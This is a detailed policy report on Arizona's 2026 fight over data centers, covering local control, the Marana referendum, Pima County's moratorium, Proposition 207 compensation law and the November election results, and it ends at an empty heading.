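
In late September, the development corporation's president, Greg LaVann, told the county supervisors that the corporation had not taken a position on data centers (Vargas, 2026, *GYEDC says data centers are not a target industry*). The corporation exists to attract employers, but it had decided not to pursue data centers, at least for now.

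## The Tucson argument that opposition is about control

People in Tucson had been arguing about data centers for about a year when Mayes made her call. On 12 September 2026, Tucson's Arizona Daily Star published one defense of it, Tim Steller's column *Data center opposition is about gaining some control*. According to the column's published summary, Mayes was just voicing people's wish for some control.

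If Steller is right, much of the September debate didn't address the main reason for the opposition. Better cooling and fairer electricity rates limit the harm a data center does, but they don't give anyone a say in whether it gets built. People could still resent a data center that used little water and paid all its own costs if they first heard of it after the county had sold the land.

Tucson's council member for Ward 4 had written something similar in a city newsletter in August 2025, after the council voted against annexing the Project Blue site. The member described residents' distrust of the project, the government, corporations and technology companies, and "a growing sense that control is slipping away from everyday people". The member saw the vote as a rare chance to take some of that power back, but also gave water and energy use as reasons for it, so the newsletter supports Steller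 only in part. The member conceded that Beale might build outside the city anyway, as it is now doing, and leave Tucson with none of the benefits.

Deseret News (2026) instead attributed the opposition to bipartisan concern about scarce water and rising energy costs, citing fights against data centers in heavily Democratic Tucson, conservative-leaning Marana and Republican Chandler. This pattern fits Steller's explanation equally well, because people in both parties dislike having decisions made without them.

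### Whose control

"Control" can mean that residents have a say over a project through a public hearing or a vote, that a city or county keeps its legal authority over land, or that the state sets one rule for everyone. People on opposite sides of the moratorium debate can all say they favor control because they mean different things by it.

Marana is the clearest case of conflict. On 6 January 2026, after hours of public comment, every council member present voted to rezone two parcels of roughly 300 acres each for Beale's second project. "Marana cannot be the community that ignores opportunities," Mayor Jon Post said, according to AZ Luminaria (2026), a Tucson news site. Many of the residents involved in the fight opposed the rezoning. Activists and residents had booed the planning commission in December when it voted unanimously for it.

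Opponents felt they had no control over that decision, which was entirely the town government's to make. A statewide pause would have given them what they wanted by overruling the council they had elected. Maine's governor vetoed a moratorium because it would have overruled the town of Jay in the same way.

States can also use their power against data center opponents. The Regulatory Review's *Jockeying for Control of AI Data Centers* describes a recent West Virginia law that forbids counties and municipalities from limiting the creation of data centers "in any way". Arizona's Republican leaders also tried to limit county regulation, but Hobbs vetoed the attempt. If the legislature took these decisions away from Marana, as some in Tucson may want, a later legislature might override Tucson's decisions too.

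Sine Kerr, Andy Biggs's running mate, said she would rather leave the decision to communities. She told KTAR, a Phoenix radio station, that there was a place for data centers "with responsible guidelines and guardrails", according to the Arizona Capitol Times. In practice, leaving it to communities usually means that a council or county board decides. Kerr's policy would have let both Chandler's refusal and Marana's approval stand. It would not have helped the people who booed in Marana unless the guardrails included a way to challenge the vote.

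Hobbs also deferred to local governments, but in a narrower context. Priest reported that when she spoke in January about not telling cities what to do, she was explaining her plan for the tax exemption and a water fee, under which a city could still approve any project it liked. When she rejected a moratorium in September, she didn't say who should decide which places suit data centers.

Mayes wanted the state to write a single set of rules, and by December she also thought residents should vote on individual projects. The legislature could do both by setting minimum standards for water and power and letting each community decide whether it wanted a project that met them. Marana could then have its data center if its voters agreed, but not during the pause, for which Mayes set no end date.

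There is a reasonable case for limiting a willing town's authority. The AI Now Institute's *Enact a Federal Moratorium on New Data Centers* points out that when a data center connects to the grid in one town, bills can rise for everyone the utility serves. The institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, uses this to argue for national action, but the same reasoning supports state rules on electricity costs. It is much less persuasive for noise, traffic or heat from rooftop chillers, which mostly affect people nearby. A state could set electricity rules for everyone and leave the rest to towns, which would limit Marana's authority far less than a pause would.

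### Whether local governments are outmatched

The Salon commentary *"Local control" of data centers is a Big Tech con* attacks positions like Kerr's. Its main example is Wisconsin, where both major-party candidates for governor supported local control but not a moratorium. The article argues that "local communities" really means local governments, which are short of money and no match for very large technology companies. It traces this weakness to the decline in federal aid, from 15–25 percent of municipal revenue in the late 1970s to 3 percent by the 2000s. A council that is short of money finds it hard to turn down a large new taxpayer.

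The commentary's examples are uneven. In Marietta, Georgia, the city council voted five to two to approve a data center while a crowd chanted against it. The council had passed a six-month moratorium earlier in the year, but members said it didn't cover a proposal filed before it took effect. In Fort Worth, Texas, the mayor and eight council members had together accepted $46,000 from the chief executive of a company whose data center they later helped advance. In Memphis, the mayor's office and the chamber of commerce used a loophole to avoid the usual rezoning and hearings for an xAI data center, and neighbors learned of it at a press conference. A better-funded planning department might not have fixed the problems with money in Fort Worth or procedure in Memphis, and the Marietta council may simply have wanted the project.

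Arizona's record offers some support for Salon's view. Axios reported that residents face "an army of lawyers and lobbyists" and that elected officials almost always approve data centers. It found only two recent projects that a local government had blocked, in Chandler and Tucson, and the Tucson one, Project Blue, had already come back. But a high approval rate doesn't prove that companies overpowered the councils. Some local officials, including Mayor Post, wanted the jobs and revenue, and Marana had written its own rules for hyperscale projects a year before it approved one.

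The state's own findings are better evidence. Its resiliency office described communities as "overwhelmed" and found a "disconnect" between the state's energy policy and local conditions, according to the Arizona Capitol Times. This weakens the case for simply leaving data centers to communities. A county with a handful of planners already has authority over land, but it may lack someone who can check a developer's water estimate or read a power contract. The state could pay for that help without stopping approvals.

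Chandler's decision shows that a city can resist pressure to accept a data center. *Embrace AI data centers or face federal intervention* (McDonald, 2025) reported that city staff had argued the project didn't fit the city's plans for the area. The council unanimously rejected it despite Kyrsten Sinema's warning.

The federal government had not intervened by the spring. Snell & Wilmer's *Building in Arizona's Data Center Boom* (2026), a law firm's guide for developers, concluded in March that federal orders were not overriding the state and local rules that matter most to a project's finances. President Trump's December 2025 order on AI would exempt data center infrastructure from a proposed federal law overriding state AI laws, though The Regulatory Review cautions that this exemption is narrow. The order also directs federal agencies to look for funding they could withhold from states with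 "onerous AI laws", and that provision has no matching exemption for data centers. A statewide moratorium might therefore put federal money at risk, although it is unclear whether it would count as an AI law.

Local governments may also be gaining bargaining power. Fulton (2026), in *Five Steps Local Communities Can Take To Deal With Data Centers*, wrote in November that developers see the resistance and are more willing to make concessions, and that communities have more leverage than they realize. The 80 percent cut at La Osa, near Eloy, is consistent with this, as is Project Blue's switch to air cooling, though Beale switched to get around Tucson rather than to satisfy it.

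Project Blue suggests that even a council with the money and expertise to bargain hard can lose a project to a neighbor with weaker rules. The AI Now Institute describes a similar case near Memphis, where a developer met opposition and moved a project across the state line. Statewide rules would keep developers from seeking weaker rules elsewhere in Arizona, but wouldn't stop them from moving to Nevada.

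### The Marana referendum

After the January vote, opponents of the Marana data center sought a referendum, the strongest tool residents have under Arizona law. If they collect enough signatures, the council's decision goes to voters, who may overturn it. Organizers said it would be the first data center vote on any Arizona ballot, according to Axios' *Marana data center campaign could be sign of things to come* (2026).

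They needed two petitions because the project covered two properties. One belonged to the Kai Family Trust and the other to the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints, AZBEX reported. Herb Kai sits on the Marana council, but the town told This Is Tucson that he had taken no part in discussions or votes on the project.

On 4 February a committee called Arizonans for Responsible Development filed about 2,800 signatures for each property, roughly twice the 1,400 valid signatures required. Worker Power, a political group with ties to organized labor and long experience with referendums, sponsored the committee. The No Desert Data Center Coalition helped collect the signatures. State law gives the town clerk 20 business days to review them (Town of Marana, 2026).

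On 18 February the coalition announced that Worker Power had tried to withdraw the petitions. Hours later the town rejected both petitions because they lacked legal descriptions of the properties, according to Real Estate Daily News (2026). Worker Power had pointed out the same flaw in its withdrawal request. Marana replied that it had no authority to return filed petitions and that the request had played no part in its decision, according to Tucson Spotlight's *Marana data center fight heads to court*.

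A legal description sets out the exact boundaries of a piece of land. The town's spokesperson, Vic Hathaway, told AZPM, Tucson's public broadcaster, that the town has the description prepared, rather than the people running a referendum. So the petitions failed because they left out text the town had commissioned. Residents sued, and the court upheld the clerk's decision because Arizona requires strict compliance with its referendum rules, according to Chamber Business News' *Court rejects referenda challenges tied to Marana development projects*. The court did not rule on whether the data center was a good idea.

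The outcome is weak evidence about what Marana wanted. Signing a petition isn't the same as voting, because some people sign when they think the public should decide, whatever they think of the project. Signatures given for that reason would support Steller's view, but nobody asked the signers why they signed. If the vote had gone ahead and the project had won, the result would also have helped test whether people who get a say will accept a data center they didn't want.

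The referendum would be hard to use elsewhere even if organizers filed every document correctly. Axios noted that Marana is small, so the campaign needed few signatures, and that Worker Power knew how to collect them. Residents also need an official decision to challenge, and many data centers are built on land already zoned for industry, where there may be no rezoning to challenge. In a separate Marana case, the court ruled that a development agreement was not open to a referendum because it carried out existing policy instead of setting new policy.

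Political consultant Chuck Coughlin, whose firm had done some work for Project Blue, told Axios that the threat of a referendum might still discourage some cities from approving data centers at all. Stacy Pearson, another consultant, told Axios it might lead developers to look for sites on county islands, which are pockets of land that a city surrounds but doesn't govern. If she is right, giving city residents more power over rezonings could push projects onto land where those residents have less say.

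### The veto of HB 2873

The legislature, meanwhile, was working on a bill that would have changed how referendums end. House Bill 2873 would have allowed petitions to be withdrawn before the public voted, which Marana said the law did not let it do. Lawmakers passed it in late April 2026, and Hobbs vetoed it in June, according to CALÓ News (2026), which reported that a lobbyist for a data center developer had pushed for it. (The article wrongly identifies the Marana development as Project Blue.)

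The bill didn't mention data centers. It was introduced in January, before the Marana petitions were filed, so it can't have begun as a response to the withdrawal attempt there, though that attempt showed how the bill might work.

Letting organizers withdraw a referendum could help them bargain, since a developer might offer a smaller building or less water use in return. But the organizers would be giving up a vote that thousands of other people had asked for. The developer would need to satisfy one committee instead of a majority of voters, and in Marana the groups that gathered the signatures didn't agree with one another.

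Natali Fierros, who directs Rural Arizona Action, called the issue one of "self-determination" and said that interfering with referendums was an attack on direct democracy. Her group had driven Marana residents to the Capitol to speak to lawmakers. The group had expected Hobbs to sign the bill, and CALÓ News suggests that public pressure may have helped change the result.

Fierros's campaign is good evidence for Steller's argument. People traveled from Marana to Phoenix to defend a procedure, over a bill that didn't mention water or electricity. But Fierros also described water as what connects Arizonans, and residents may have valued the procedure mainly as a way to stop the data center. The veto didn't save the Marana referendum, because the petitions had already failed on other grounds.

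### Whether openness would be enough

Cynthia Zwick, the state's advocate for residential utility customers, blamed the backlash on poor communication, a milder explanation than Steller's. Hobbs's energy task force had reached a similar conclusion in April. According to Arizona Capitol Times' *Governor unveils state strategic energy plan* (2026), the task force recommended that Arizona require developers to talk to communities early and invest in local priorities, or reward those that do. It also recommended that the state work with local governments to inform the public.

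Telling people about a project doesn't give them the power to refuse it. Maren Mahoney, who chaired the task force, said communities should feel "empowered" and have the resources to "engage and attract these developments" (quoted in AZ Central's *Data centers’ growing demand is a focus of Hobbs’ Arizona energy plan* (2026)). She was describing help for communities that want data centers on good terms. The task force also wanted a central permitting council for energy projects and faster state permits, which would leave residents less time to respond to the power plants and power lines that data centers need.

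Some opponents do want information first. Before the January vote, Mellars, in *Initial Moratorium Proposal*, asked Marana to pause the project for 180 days because "too much remains unknown about critical issues". The town could have agreed without rejecting the data center, and the delay would have shown whether answers changed any minds. The Brookings Institution commentary *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* (2026) argues that a pause works only if officials use it to collect data and bring companies and residents together. It adds that public estimates of data centers' effects vary widely because researchers can't see the companies' figures.

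Other opponents are unlikely to be satisfied by more facts. The No Desert Data Center Coalition's *Resources* page has the slogan "Not. One. Drop.", which rules out even a data center that discloses all its water use. The page's first topic is rising energy costs. A household worried about its electric bill might want to see a utility's contract with a data center, but that won't lower the bill. Only the Corporation Commission can change most of the rates, and local hearings and town votes don't bind it.

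Salon's commentary goes further and dismisses a ban on nondisclosure agreements as "procedural theatre", arguing that a poor town would make the same bad deal in public. That is too cynical for Arizona, where the Tucson council refused to supply Project Blue with water once residents knew how much it would use. But the Ward 4 newsletter recalled that Pima County had already sold and rezoned the land by the time the council and the public had the details. Openness is much more useful before a vote than after it, and requiring developers to disclose water and power demand before any rezoning would be a small burden on them.

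The response to Project Blue's redesign is probably the best test of Steller's argument. The redesign removed most of the planned on-site water use, yet the coalition kept fighting and sued the county. If on-site water had been the whole problem, the opposition should have shrunk. But air cooling needs more electricity, which gave people worried about power a new reason to object, and the lawsuit might have been the only legal means left to stop the project.

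A desire for local control explains statewide opposition less well. Most of the voters who opposed new data centers in the Noble poll probably don't live near a proposed site. Some may distrust the industry more generally. The Arizona Capitol Times found voters growing skeptical of both data centers and automatic license plate readers, and the plate readers use hardly any water or power. Neither giving neighbors a vote on each project nor a pause that ended with more data centers would do much to address that distrust.

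## Pima County's pause and the law on compensating landowners

On 22 September 2026, three weeks after Mayes asked for a statewide pause, Pima County's Board of Supervisors voted three to two for a 120-day moratorium on new data centers. It covers only the unincorporated parts of the county, which lie outside Tucson, Marana and the other municipalities. The supervisors weakened it at the last minute, apparently because of legal advice. Critics say the county risked breaching Proposition 207, a property law that would also apply to a statewide pause.

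### The health report and the vote

Before Mayes called for a statewide pause, Pima County's supervisors voted three to two in mid-August to have staff draft a moratorium, according to Schmidt (2026) in *Pima County Considers Temporary Ban on Data Centers*. Supervisor Matt Heinz said he wanted developers to know the rules and residents to know which projects the county was considering. He said the pause would not affect Project Blue, which was already under construction.

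The county had also been studying data centers' effects on health, in a partnership with the Johns Hopkins Bloomberg School of Public Health that began during the Project Blue dispute. The county's Board of Health reviewed the resulting 20-page report in May 2026 but did not release it until late August, Ferguson reports. Air quality was a major concern. Data centers keep diesel generators for power failures, and the generators emit nitrogen oxides, which help form ground-level ozone. Pima County's ozone is already just below the federal limit. If it exceeds the limit, local businesses could face inspections and emission controls like those Maricopa County already imposes.

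Ferguson points out that the report does not mention that Project Blue is down the street from a county monitoring station with some of the highest ozone readings. The report also does not cover how utilities would generate the extra electricity. Critics blame most of the ozone on traffic from the nearby interstate. The county can't regulate car exhaust, but it can set rules for generators, and the findings are a stronger argument for such rules than for a halt to all data centers. The findings also matter legally, because Arizona law is more lenient toward limits on land use that protect public health.

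On 8 September the supervisors tightened two policies they had adopted after the Project Blue dispute, one on nondisclosure agreements and one on reviewing projects before they reach the board. Both now cover any large user of water or power, according to Tucson Daily Brief's *Pima County Widens Post-Project Blue Scrutiny to Big Water and Power Users* (2026). The water threshold equals about 275 acre-feet a year, nearly three times what the redesigned Project Blue may pump. The power threshold covers any project that needs a substation of 115 kilovolts or more, so it is more likely than the water threshold to apply to an air-cooled data center.

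Two weeks later the board took up the moratorium, which Tucson Daily Brief's *Pima County Board of Supervisors* (2026) lists as Resolution No. 2026-56. Just before the public discussion, the supervisors met for about an hour in a closed session that was not on the agenda, with County Attorney Laura Conover present. When they returned, they amended the resolution to exempt Project Blue and Project Gravel, a data center planned for the site of a former chemical plant. These were the only two data centers the county said it was discussing with developers.

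Jennifer Allen, Andrés Cano and Heinz voted for the amended moratorium, and Rex Scott and Steve Christy voted against it. Scott, who had supported the amendment, attributed both of his votes to "legal counsel the Board has received from the County Attorney's Office". Ferguson (2026), in *A moratorium for no one*, guessed that someone had threatened to sue, but several supervisors would not confirm or deny it. Scott's remark shows only that the lawyers saw a risk, not which law worried them.

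### What the pause stopped

The moratorium did not stop any project that the county has publicly identified. It could delay a developer who had not yet submitted plans, but the developer might lose little time. Ferguson notes that the county takes several months to process a data center permit anyway.

The exemption let Project Gravel continue, although some early coverage had suggested that the pause could stop what was probably the same project. Tucson Daily Brief's *Pima County halts new data centers for 120 days* (2026) cited a Green Valley News report that the pause could stop a data center near Sahuarita, a town south of Tucson. The county's pause also does not apply to projects inside cities and towns, which Ferguson's count of at least five proposed data centers in Pima County may include.

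The supervisors may still get a vote on part of Project Gravel, because the substation that TRICO Electric Cooperative plans to build on the site needs their approval. Sahuarita's mayor has said nothing related to the project will come to his town, which would make it harder for TRICO to avoid that vote by moving the substation there.

The moratorium is valuable mainly because it gives the county time to write zoning rules. Cree (2026) reported in *Pima County ponders tougher data center rules* that the proposals cover cooling systems, noise and distance from homes. A county memo suggested a minimum setback of 200 feet from residential land. That distance would do little to protect homes from heat, since Sailor's team in Phoenix detected warming up to 1,760 feet away. Heinz has also asked the health department to collect data on possible harms, which would probably mean installing air and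 noise monitors.

As of 5 December the pause is still in effect, and it expires around 20 January 2027. The supervisors are due to vote on the zoning rules on 8 December. No Desert Data Center Coalition's *There is Time to Fix Pima County’s Proposed Zoning Ordinance* calls the draft "a small step in the right direction". The coalition wants setbacks at least as large as Tucson's, independent monitoring at the operator's expense, and penalties that include fines and the loss of permits. If the board approves strong rules, they will matter much more than the four-month pause.

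### State limits on local moratoriums

Arizona has restricted local moratoriums since 1996, when the legislature declared them a matter of statewide concern. The Arizona Legislature's *11-833. Standards for enactment of moratorium; land development; limitations; definitions* requires a county to publish notice at least 30 days before a final hearing, hold the hearing and justify the moratorium in written findings.

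The required findings are the hardest part. A shortage of water, sewers or streets can justify a pause only on "urban" land, which the statute defines as land inside a city or town of more than 2,900 people. All unincorporated land counts as rural, and to pause development there a county must show a "compelling need" for other public facilities, such as police and fire stations. The statute defines that need as "a clear and imminent danger to the health and safety of the public". The county must also find that its existing rules can't prevent irrevocable harm and that the alternatives are unsatisfactory, and it must have a schedule for fixing the problem.

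Pima County evidently had this test in mind. Allen said that its zoning code "is inadequate to prevent irrevocable public harm", which is almost exactly the statute's wording. The Goldwater Institute nevertheless told the county in a letter that its moratorium was unlawful. The institute argued that a county cannot halt lawful development merely because officials want to study an industry or finish amending their code (Schmidt, 2026, *Goldwater Institute Calls Pima County’s Data Center Ban Illegal*).

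Goldwater is right that wanting to study data centers is not enough. The county has to prove a danger, and it is difficult to argue that data centers pose an imminent threat to health while exempting the only two known projects. But the exemption also made a lawsuit less likely, because those two developers had the most reason to sue.

Some of it may have been unavoidable. The statute protects development agreements and requires a way for landowners with vested rights to apply for a waiver. An owner gets a vested right by spending "substantial sums" under a permit or approval, which Project Blue's developer has probably done. It is less clear whether Project Gravel's developer has, and the county could have left that developer to apply for a waiver.

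Allen said the pause lasts four months because state law sets that limit and allows one extension. But the statute's 120-day limit applies to moratoriums on urban land, and a county may extend them for "additional periods" if it shows progress. Pima County may therefore have been able to set a longer pause, though 120 days was safer. If the supervisors want an extension under those rules, they will need to publish notice by about 21 December.

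A similar law applies to cities and towns. On 7 October Oro Valley, north of Tucson, began changing its code so that no zoning district would allow data centers automatically. In the meantime, it adopted a moratorium "to the degree possible", according to Tucson Daily Brief's *Oro Valley moves to close data center loophole, shelves 888-acre annexation* (2026).

A permanent ban might not avoid these limits. In *Legislator Request for Attorney General Investigation*, state senator Kuby (2026) asked Mayes in January to investigate the town of Chino Valley for banning large solar and wind projects, arguing that the ban was an illegal moratorium with no end date. If she is right, a town that banned data centers outright would have the same problem. A county could respond that, under the county statute, denying a permit that conflicts with zoning does not count as a moratorium. Mayes's office listed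 no outcome for the request on its *SB1487 Investigations* page.

None of this would prevent a statewide pause. These statutes restrict cities, towns and counties, and because the Legislature wrote them, it can change them with an ordinary bill.

### What Proposition 207 requires

Proposition 207 is harder to get around. Arizona voters passed it in 2006, and the Goldwater Institute's *Foothills Amicus Brief* (2024) says the institute helped draft it. (Voters approved a different Proposition 207 in 2020, which legalized recreational marijuana.)

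The Arizona Legislature's *12-1134. Diminution in value; just compensation* lets owners claim compensation if a land-use law passed after they acquired their property lowers its market value by reducing an existing right to use, divide, sell or possess it. The state or local government that enacted the law pays.

Under the Arizona Legislature's *12-1136. Definitions*, a land-use law can be a statute, rule, ordinance or resolution, so Pima County's resolution qualifies, and a statewide act would too. The "owner" is whoever holds title, so a developer with only an option to buy a site, or a lease on it, has no claim of its own. Compensation equals the drop in market value on the date of enactment.

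The law's most relevant exception covers limits that protect public health and safety, including pollution control. Other exceptions cover traditional public nuisances, rules that federal law requires, the location of utility facilities, and laws that "do not directly regulate an owner's land". The government has to prove that an exception applies.

An owner starts by demanding a specific amount in writing and does not need to apply for a permit first. If the law still applies to the land more than 90 days later, the owner can sue. The government can prevent the lawsuit by agreeing on a payment, changing or repealing the law, or promising not to enforce it on that parcel. Such a waiver also applies to later owners. Owners generally have three years to sue. Under the Arizona Legislature's *12-1135. Attorney fees and costs*, owners may recover their legal fees if they win and do not have to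 pay the government's if they lose.

The 90-day wait gives short pauses some protection. For the 90 days to run out before Pima County's moratorium ends, an affected owner would have had to demand payment by about 22 October. Christy warned that lawsuits could have "astronomical" costs, which the county would pay from its general fund because it insures itself. Large losses seem unlikely, because the two known projects are exempt and the delay is only four months.

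The legislature cannot exempt data center laws from Proposition 207 by an ordinary majority vote. Under Proposition 105, which voters passed in 1998, lawmakers may not repeal a voter-approved law. They can amend one only with three-quarters of the votes in each chamber, and only if the change furthers the law's purpose. It would be hard to argue that excluding a group of landowners furthers the purpose of a law meant to compensate them. Lawmakers could instead ask voters to approve the change, but that would take until the next statewide election.

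### An example with invented numbers

Suppose someone bought 100 acres of industrial land in 2018, and the zoning allows a data center there without further council approval. A data center developer would pay $10 million for the land, and a warehouse builder would pay $4 million. Suppose also that buyers expect to earn 10 percent a year on money tied up in land, so they pay less if they have to wait to build.

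| New law (invented example) | Market value afterward | Possible compensation |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent ban on data centers | $4 million | $6 million |
| 120-day pause | $9.7 million | $0.3 million |
| One-year pause | $9.1 million | $0.9 million |
| Open-ended pause that buyers think is equally likely to end after three years or never | $5.8 million | $4.2 million |
| One-year pause on rezonings only | $10 million | None |

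The open-ended pause costs nearly five times as much as the one-year pause because buyers have to allow for the chance that it never ends. The statute measures the loss on the date of enactment, so the state might owe most of that money even if it lifted the pause after six months. Mayes didn't set a firm end date, which would save taxpayers a lot of money.

The owner in the last row already has the necessary zoning, so a pause on rezonings takes nothing away. A farmland owner who hoped for a rezoning might see the land's price fall, but would probably have a weak claim, because hoping for permission is not an existing right. In either case, the state could also avoid paying by granting a waiver that lets the owner build.

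### The $350 million claim against Marana

Marana is now deciding whether to grant one. TMR Investors is the majority owner and developer of about 1,780 acres in the Tortolita area. On 30 July it demanded $350 million from the town, claiming that the data center rules Marana adopted in December 2024 had reduced the value of its land. Tucson Daily Brief's *Marana council ties 3-3 on letting a developer skip data center rezoning* (2026) details a proposed settlement. In the Arizona Daily Star, Cree's *Marana council delays vote on data center zoning exception* (2026) calls TMR's action a lawsuit, while AZPM's *Marana considers agreement with developer over $350 million data center claim* (2026) calls it a claim. TMR could have sued once the 90-day waiting period ended on 28 October.

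Under the settlement, TMR would drop its claim, and Marana would let it build a data center on up to 93.17 acres without a rezoning or its public hearings. Town staff would still review the design. Most of the town's rules on water, power and noise would continue to apply as terms of the agreement, as would the noise and decommissioning rules the council added in October. TMR would also give the town $4 million for public projects and about 15 acres to a veterans' cemetery, but only if someone built a data center.

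The town would not supply drinking water for cooling, so the operator would probably use a well. The agreement sets no limit on pumping. It would require the operator to offset the groundwater with other water or storage credits, or to pay $600 per acre-foot, a fee that would rise each year. "I don't think people out in that area can drink dollars," said Jackie McGuire, a council member. At the starting fee, pumping as much as Project Blue's permits allow would cost less than $58,000 a year. That is trivial for a large data center, and it wouldn't restore a neighbor's dry well.

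McGuire also called TMR's claim weak, and the amount does look high. The area's plan allows industry on only 93.17 acres. If only that land lost value, the claim comes to almost $3.8 million an acre. Spread over all 1,780 acres, it is about $197,000 an acre, but TMR would then have to explain why rules on data centers devalued land where the plan does not allow industry. TMR would also have to show that it had a right to build a data center before December 2024. Marana could argue that its rules protect health and safety, which seems more persuasive for noise limits than for a requirement to seek a rezoning.

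On 1 December the council split three to three, with Herb Kai not voting. The motion added a condition that the developer follow any data center rules the council adopts later. Town staff had not discussed that condition with TMR, and McGuire wanted two weeks to work out how to enforce it. The council will take up the question again on 15 December.

A town can therefore lose some control over a data center even if no court rules against it. The council has to weigh a small chance of a very large judgment against a settlement that costs it no money. But under the settlement, residents would lose the hearings and probably any chance of a referendum. One resident noted that TMR's permission would have no end date. Other Marana landowners may be able to bring similar claims until December 2027, and a generous settlement would encourage them to file.

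### What this means for a statewide pause

TMR's demand is about six times the $57 million that the state expected to save through 2029 by pausing its tax break. This comparison doesn't indicate what a court would award, but it explains why the Arizona Daily Star's *Arizona law could be a costly hurdle for data center crackdown* treats Proposition 207 as a serious obstacle to stricter rules.

The riskiest kind of pause would halt construction on sites that already have permits. Owners there can point to definite rights and money they have spent, and Proposition 207 doesn't prevent them from also bringing constitutional claims. An open-ended pause on building permits would also be expensive where zoning already allows data centers. Omitting a size threshold would increase the number of possible claimants.

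A one-year pause on rezonings would carry much less risk under Proposition 207. The Corporation Commission could also delay new power agreements between utilities and data centers with little risk, because a rule about selling electricity does not directly regulate land. Utilities and developers might still challenge the delay on other grounds. Pausing the tax break is safe under Proposition 207 because it does not directly regulate land either.

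A pause on rezonings would not affect developers who already have suitable zoning, and exempting every advanced project could leave the state with something like Pima County's moratorium. The state could instead impose a broader pause and grant waivers to owners who demanded compensation. Waivers would limit the cost to the state, but they would favor owners who could afford good lawyers and let development proceed on some of the most valuable sites.

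The wording of a bill would also affect who compensates landowners. If the legislature stopped approvals itself, claims would go to the state. If it allowed counties to adopt pauses, the counties would be enacting the land-use laws and would probably have to pay. A law that ordered cities to pass their own moratoriums might leave them liable too, because the compensation law exempts rules required by federal law but not those required by state law. Cities and counties therefore have good reason to want the state statute to impose the halt directly.

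The main legal disagreement is over the exception for health and safety. The No Desert Data Center Coalition argues that it would let Pima County ban data centers entirely. Jon Riches, an attorney at the Goldwater Institute, says that moratoriums on data centers violate property rights and that local governments should apply restrictions consistently to similar land uses. A court would probably ask why a data center's diesel generators justified a ban if a hospital or factory could install the same ones.

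Some of Mayes's reasons fit the exception better than others. Limits on generator exhaust fit best, since the statute names pollution control. Protecting a community's drinking water is also a plausible health measure, though it is a weaker reason to stop an air-cooled data center. Higher electricity bills are mainly an economic harm, so legislation that relied on them would be easier to challenge than legislation based on local evidence about air, water or heat. Pima County has only begun to collect that evidence.

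## From the campaign to a promised bill, September to December 2026

In the November election, Mayes beat her Republican opponent, state Senate President Warren Petersen, and Democrats won control of the legislature, so lawmakers might now pass a statewide pause. But Hobbs has still not endorsed one, and SpaceX may get its main local permit for an enormous data center in Cochise County before the legislature meets in January.

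### The debate and the Ahwatukee town hall

Mayes and Petersen disagreed sharply about data centers in a September debate. *How should Arizona handle data centers?* (Beck, 2026) lists the subject among several that divided them. Mayes was campaigning for the pause. Petersen had presided over the Senate when it passed the June budget, which suspended new tax exemptions for the industry, and House Bill 2873, on withdrawing referendums. Neither measure limited where companies could build.

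In October, Mayes answered the objection that a pause would hurt Arizona's technology industry. "You can be a tech hub and not build data centers," she told a Politico podcast, as Colman reported in *‘We don’t need 50 more data centers.’* (2026). She is right about chip factories and most software companies, which don't need servers nearby. She also said Arizona doesn't have the water, but that argument is weaker against the air-cooled designs that developers now prefer.

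Mayes campaigned most directly against a 38-acre data center campus that Menlo Digital planned near homes in Ahwatukee, at the southern edge of Phoenix. Residents were already complaining in July about noise, heat and air quality (Luthi, 2026, *Ahwatukee residents push back on proposed 38-acre Menlo Digital data center*). Mayes announced a town hall on the project in the same press release as her call for a pause. At the town hall, held in Mesa on 14 October, dozens of people from the Phoenix area told her their concerns (Beck, 2026, *'A very serious health concern'*).

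By then the Ahwatukee data center was under construction, so a pause on approvals would come too late to stop it. Mayes still named it in November as one of two projects she would like to pause. Pausing it would require halting construction, which would carry the greatest risk of compensation claims under Proposition 207.

In November the neighbors' group, the Ahwatukee Community Alliance, instead filed an $11 million notice of claim against Phoenix, the step that comes before a lawsuit against a public body in Arizona. The group complains of noise, lower property values and permits that it says the city fast-tracked, according to *Homeowners accuse Phoenix of "backroom deals" in $11 million data center claim* (Webb, 2026). Marana, by contrast, faces a claim from a landowner who says its data center rules are too strict.

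### The results on 3 November

By the next morning, the Associated Press had projected wins for Mayes, Hobbs and Secretary of State Adrian Fontes, according to FOX 10 Phoenix's *2026 Election* (2026). Democrats also won both chambers of the legislature. That gave them control of the governorship and the legislature for the first time in 60 years, according to Boan's *Arizona Democrats Call For Data Center Moratorium In 2027* (2026).

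| Office | Result | Power over a pause |
|---|---|---|
| Attorney general | Mayes beat Petersen | Can help draft a bill but has no vote on it |
| Governor | Hobbs beat Andy Biggs | Can sign or veto a bill |
| Legislature | Democrats won both chambers | Must pass a bill |
| Corporation Commission | Clara Pratte and Jonathon Hill, both Democrats, beat Kevin Thompson and Ralph Heap | Approves power agreements, but not zoning |

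The Corporation Commission changed less than the legislature did. Only two of its five seats were on the ballot, and Republicans hold the other three (Hense, 2026, *2026 Arizona General Election Results*), so Pratte and Hill will need at least one Republican vote to delay a power agreement or impose a stricter tariff.

### Whether data centers moved votes

The Noble poll in August found that most Arizona voters wanted limits on data centers. Before the election, Colman suggested that the backlash against data centers might help Democrats take the state House. He cited a Politico poll in which 41 percent of respondents opposed a data center within three miles of their home, up from 28 percent in January. A week after the election, Priest concluded that the backlash had "helped propel" Democrats to their victories.

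These polls show that the issue was popular, but not that it changed votes. Voters who disliked data centers could act on that only in races where the candidates disagreed about them, as Mayes and Petersen did. Hobbs and Biggs mostly agreed, since both wanted to end the tax break and neither wanted a statewide moratorium, so data centers probably explain little of Hobbs's win.

Republicans had a simpler explanation, that 2026 was a bad year for them everywhere. *Arizona GOP candidates reflect on losses* (Fischer and Riley, 2026) reported that Biggs acknowledged the defeat may have been inevitable. The breadth of the losses supports him. *Arizona Democrats could sweep statewide races with eyes on reshaping policy* (Chenoweth, 2026) reported that Democrats were close to sweeping the statewide offices the day after the vote. Two of those offices, state treasurer and superintendent of public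 instruction, have little to do with data centers. Anger about data centers could still have brought out voters who then supported the whole ticket, but a national swing toward Democrats explains the pattern more easily.

The Corporation Commission race is where an effect is most likely. The commission's members decide who pays for the power data centers use, Pratte and Hill campaigned on strict rules for the industry, and Thompson had drawn criticism over his firm's data center client. But voters were also facing two large rate requests that had other causes.

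A better test would compare Mayes's margin with those of other Democrats in each precinct, to see whether she did unusually well near proposed data centers. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison. Opposition to data centers may have helped Democrats in some close races, but there is no good evidence so far that it decided control of the legislature.

### What Democrats plan for 2027

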